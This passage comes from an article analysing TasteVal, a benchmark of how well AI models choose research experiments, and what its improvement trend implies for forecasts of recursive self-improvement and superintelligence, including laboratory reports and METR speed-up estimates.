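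In the model, the index rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of effective compute, so the change multiplies $m$ by 8/4.6, or about 1.74. If $m$ and $\beta$ both started at 1, every doubling of software would take the same time before the change. With $m = 1.74$, a 12-month doubling would be followed by doublings of 7.2 and then 4.3 months.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
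|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The AI Futures Project defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses the best humans by twice as much as the best humans surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The extrapolations depend on the recent trend continuing, on taste improving as quickly in leading laboratories as on TasteVal, and on untested skills such as choosing problems keeping pace. The measurement is also less decisive than the table suggests, because the 95% interval for the doubling rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points and includes Kokotajlo's original 8.

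The two groups are not fully independent either, since Kokotajlo and two colleagues helped design TasteVal. Early results had led one of those colleagues, Eli Lifland, to raise his estimate of how fast taste improves. Kokotajlo's estimate was already higher and he left it unchanged, so the same evidence is not counted twice in the 51%.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* had found that AI's effect on research was still too small for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to that paper's calculation. Doubling every 4.6 points is equivalent to about 15% more experimental computing per point. If research were fully automated, this gain would make progress self-sustaining for most of the values the paper considered plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining only for the upper half of those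 values, and for none of them if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

### Tasks with quick feedback

TasteVal's tasks are easier to learn from than much of the research at a leading laboratory, because scoring usually takes under ten minutes, the scores have little noise, and every experiment fits on one chip. An agent may be much worse at choosing what to try when results take months, and findings from such small runs may not hold for large models.

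Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this objection by hiding the scoring method and validation data on four tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Since both roughly halved, clear scores may raise the multiplier without changing how fast it grows. This reply is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak because the test covers only two models and neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt the harder versions and might have done worse on them too. The test also doesn't show how the models would perform if they had to wait three months for a score.

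The benchmark may understate what models can do, because an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to improve the set-up around the models. Dividing the work between researcher and coder seems to have made little difference. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 with the separate coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself.

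### A trend of less than a year

The three-month doubling time comes from models released over less than a year, which is a short period for extrapolating to the end of the decade. The estimate holds up under several checks, including leaving out the two newest models. Some related measures have improved more slowly. Final scores did not accelerate, and the ability to forecast results apparently did not either. When models predicted the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments, the best had closed about half the gap between the error of a very simple guess and the smallest error that noise allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by about October 2030.

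The multiplier also has a practical limit on these tasks. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, or one for every 1.7 GPU-hours. If a model matched the expert's final score with its first experiment of that length, its multiplier would be about 24. At the current rate of improvement, models would reach that level in roughly ten months, and could then raise the multiplier only by getting the same result from shorter experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn can extend the scale by comparing new models with strong older ones instead of with people, but a multiplier of 100 would then no longer mean that a model matches an expert with a hundredth of the computing.

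The trend could also speed up if laboratories start training models specifically to choose good experiments, which they may not yet do. The studies of training on real and predicted results suggest that such training can work, at least on small models.

### Conflicting reports from the laboratories

If AI already chooses experiments as well as experts do, the leading laboratories should be making faster progress. The laboratories have given conflicting accounts of whether they are. Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 as evidence that AI is automating a large amount of their research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI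 betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In an April 2026 survey described in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Anthropic's staff estimated the speed-up from AI at 4 times on average. The update treats this as evidence about coding but says employees probably overestimate the speed-up, and Kokotajlo's own estimate is 2 times. A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought its method was biased towards low results. Even a large speed-up in coding may do little for overall progress if a shortage of chips holds up experiments.

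METR has since estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecasts earlier. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo's August parameters had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029, so the 2030.5 in the table above is already out of date.

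METR's estimate is evidence that AI is speeding up research, but the cause could be faster coding as easily as better judgment. A laboratory could test this by randomly assigning projects to two groups, with agents choosing the experiments in one and staff in the other. Both groups would need the same coding agents and number of chips.
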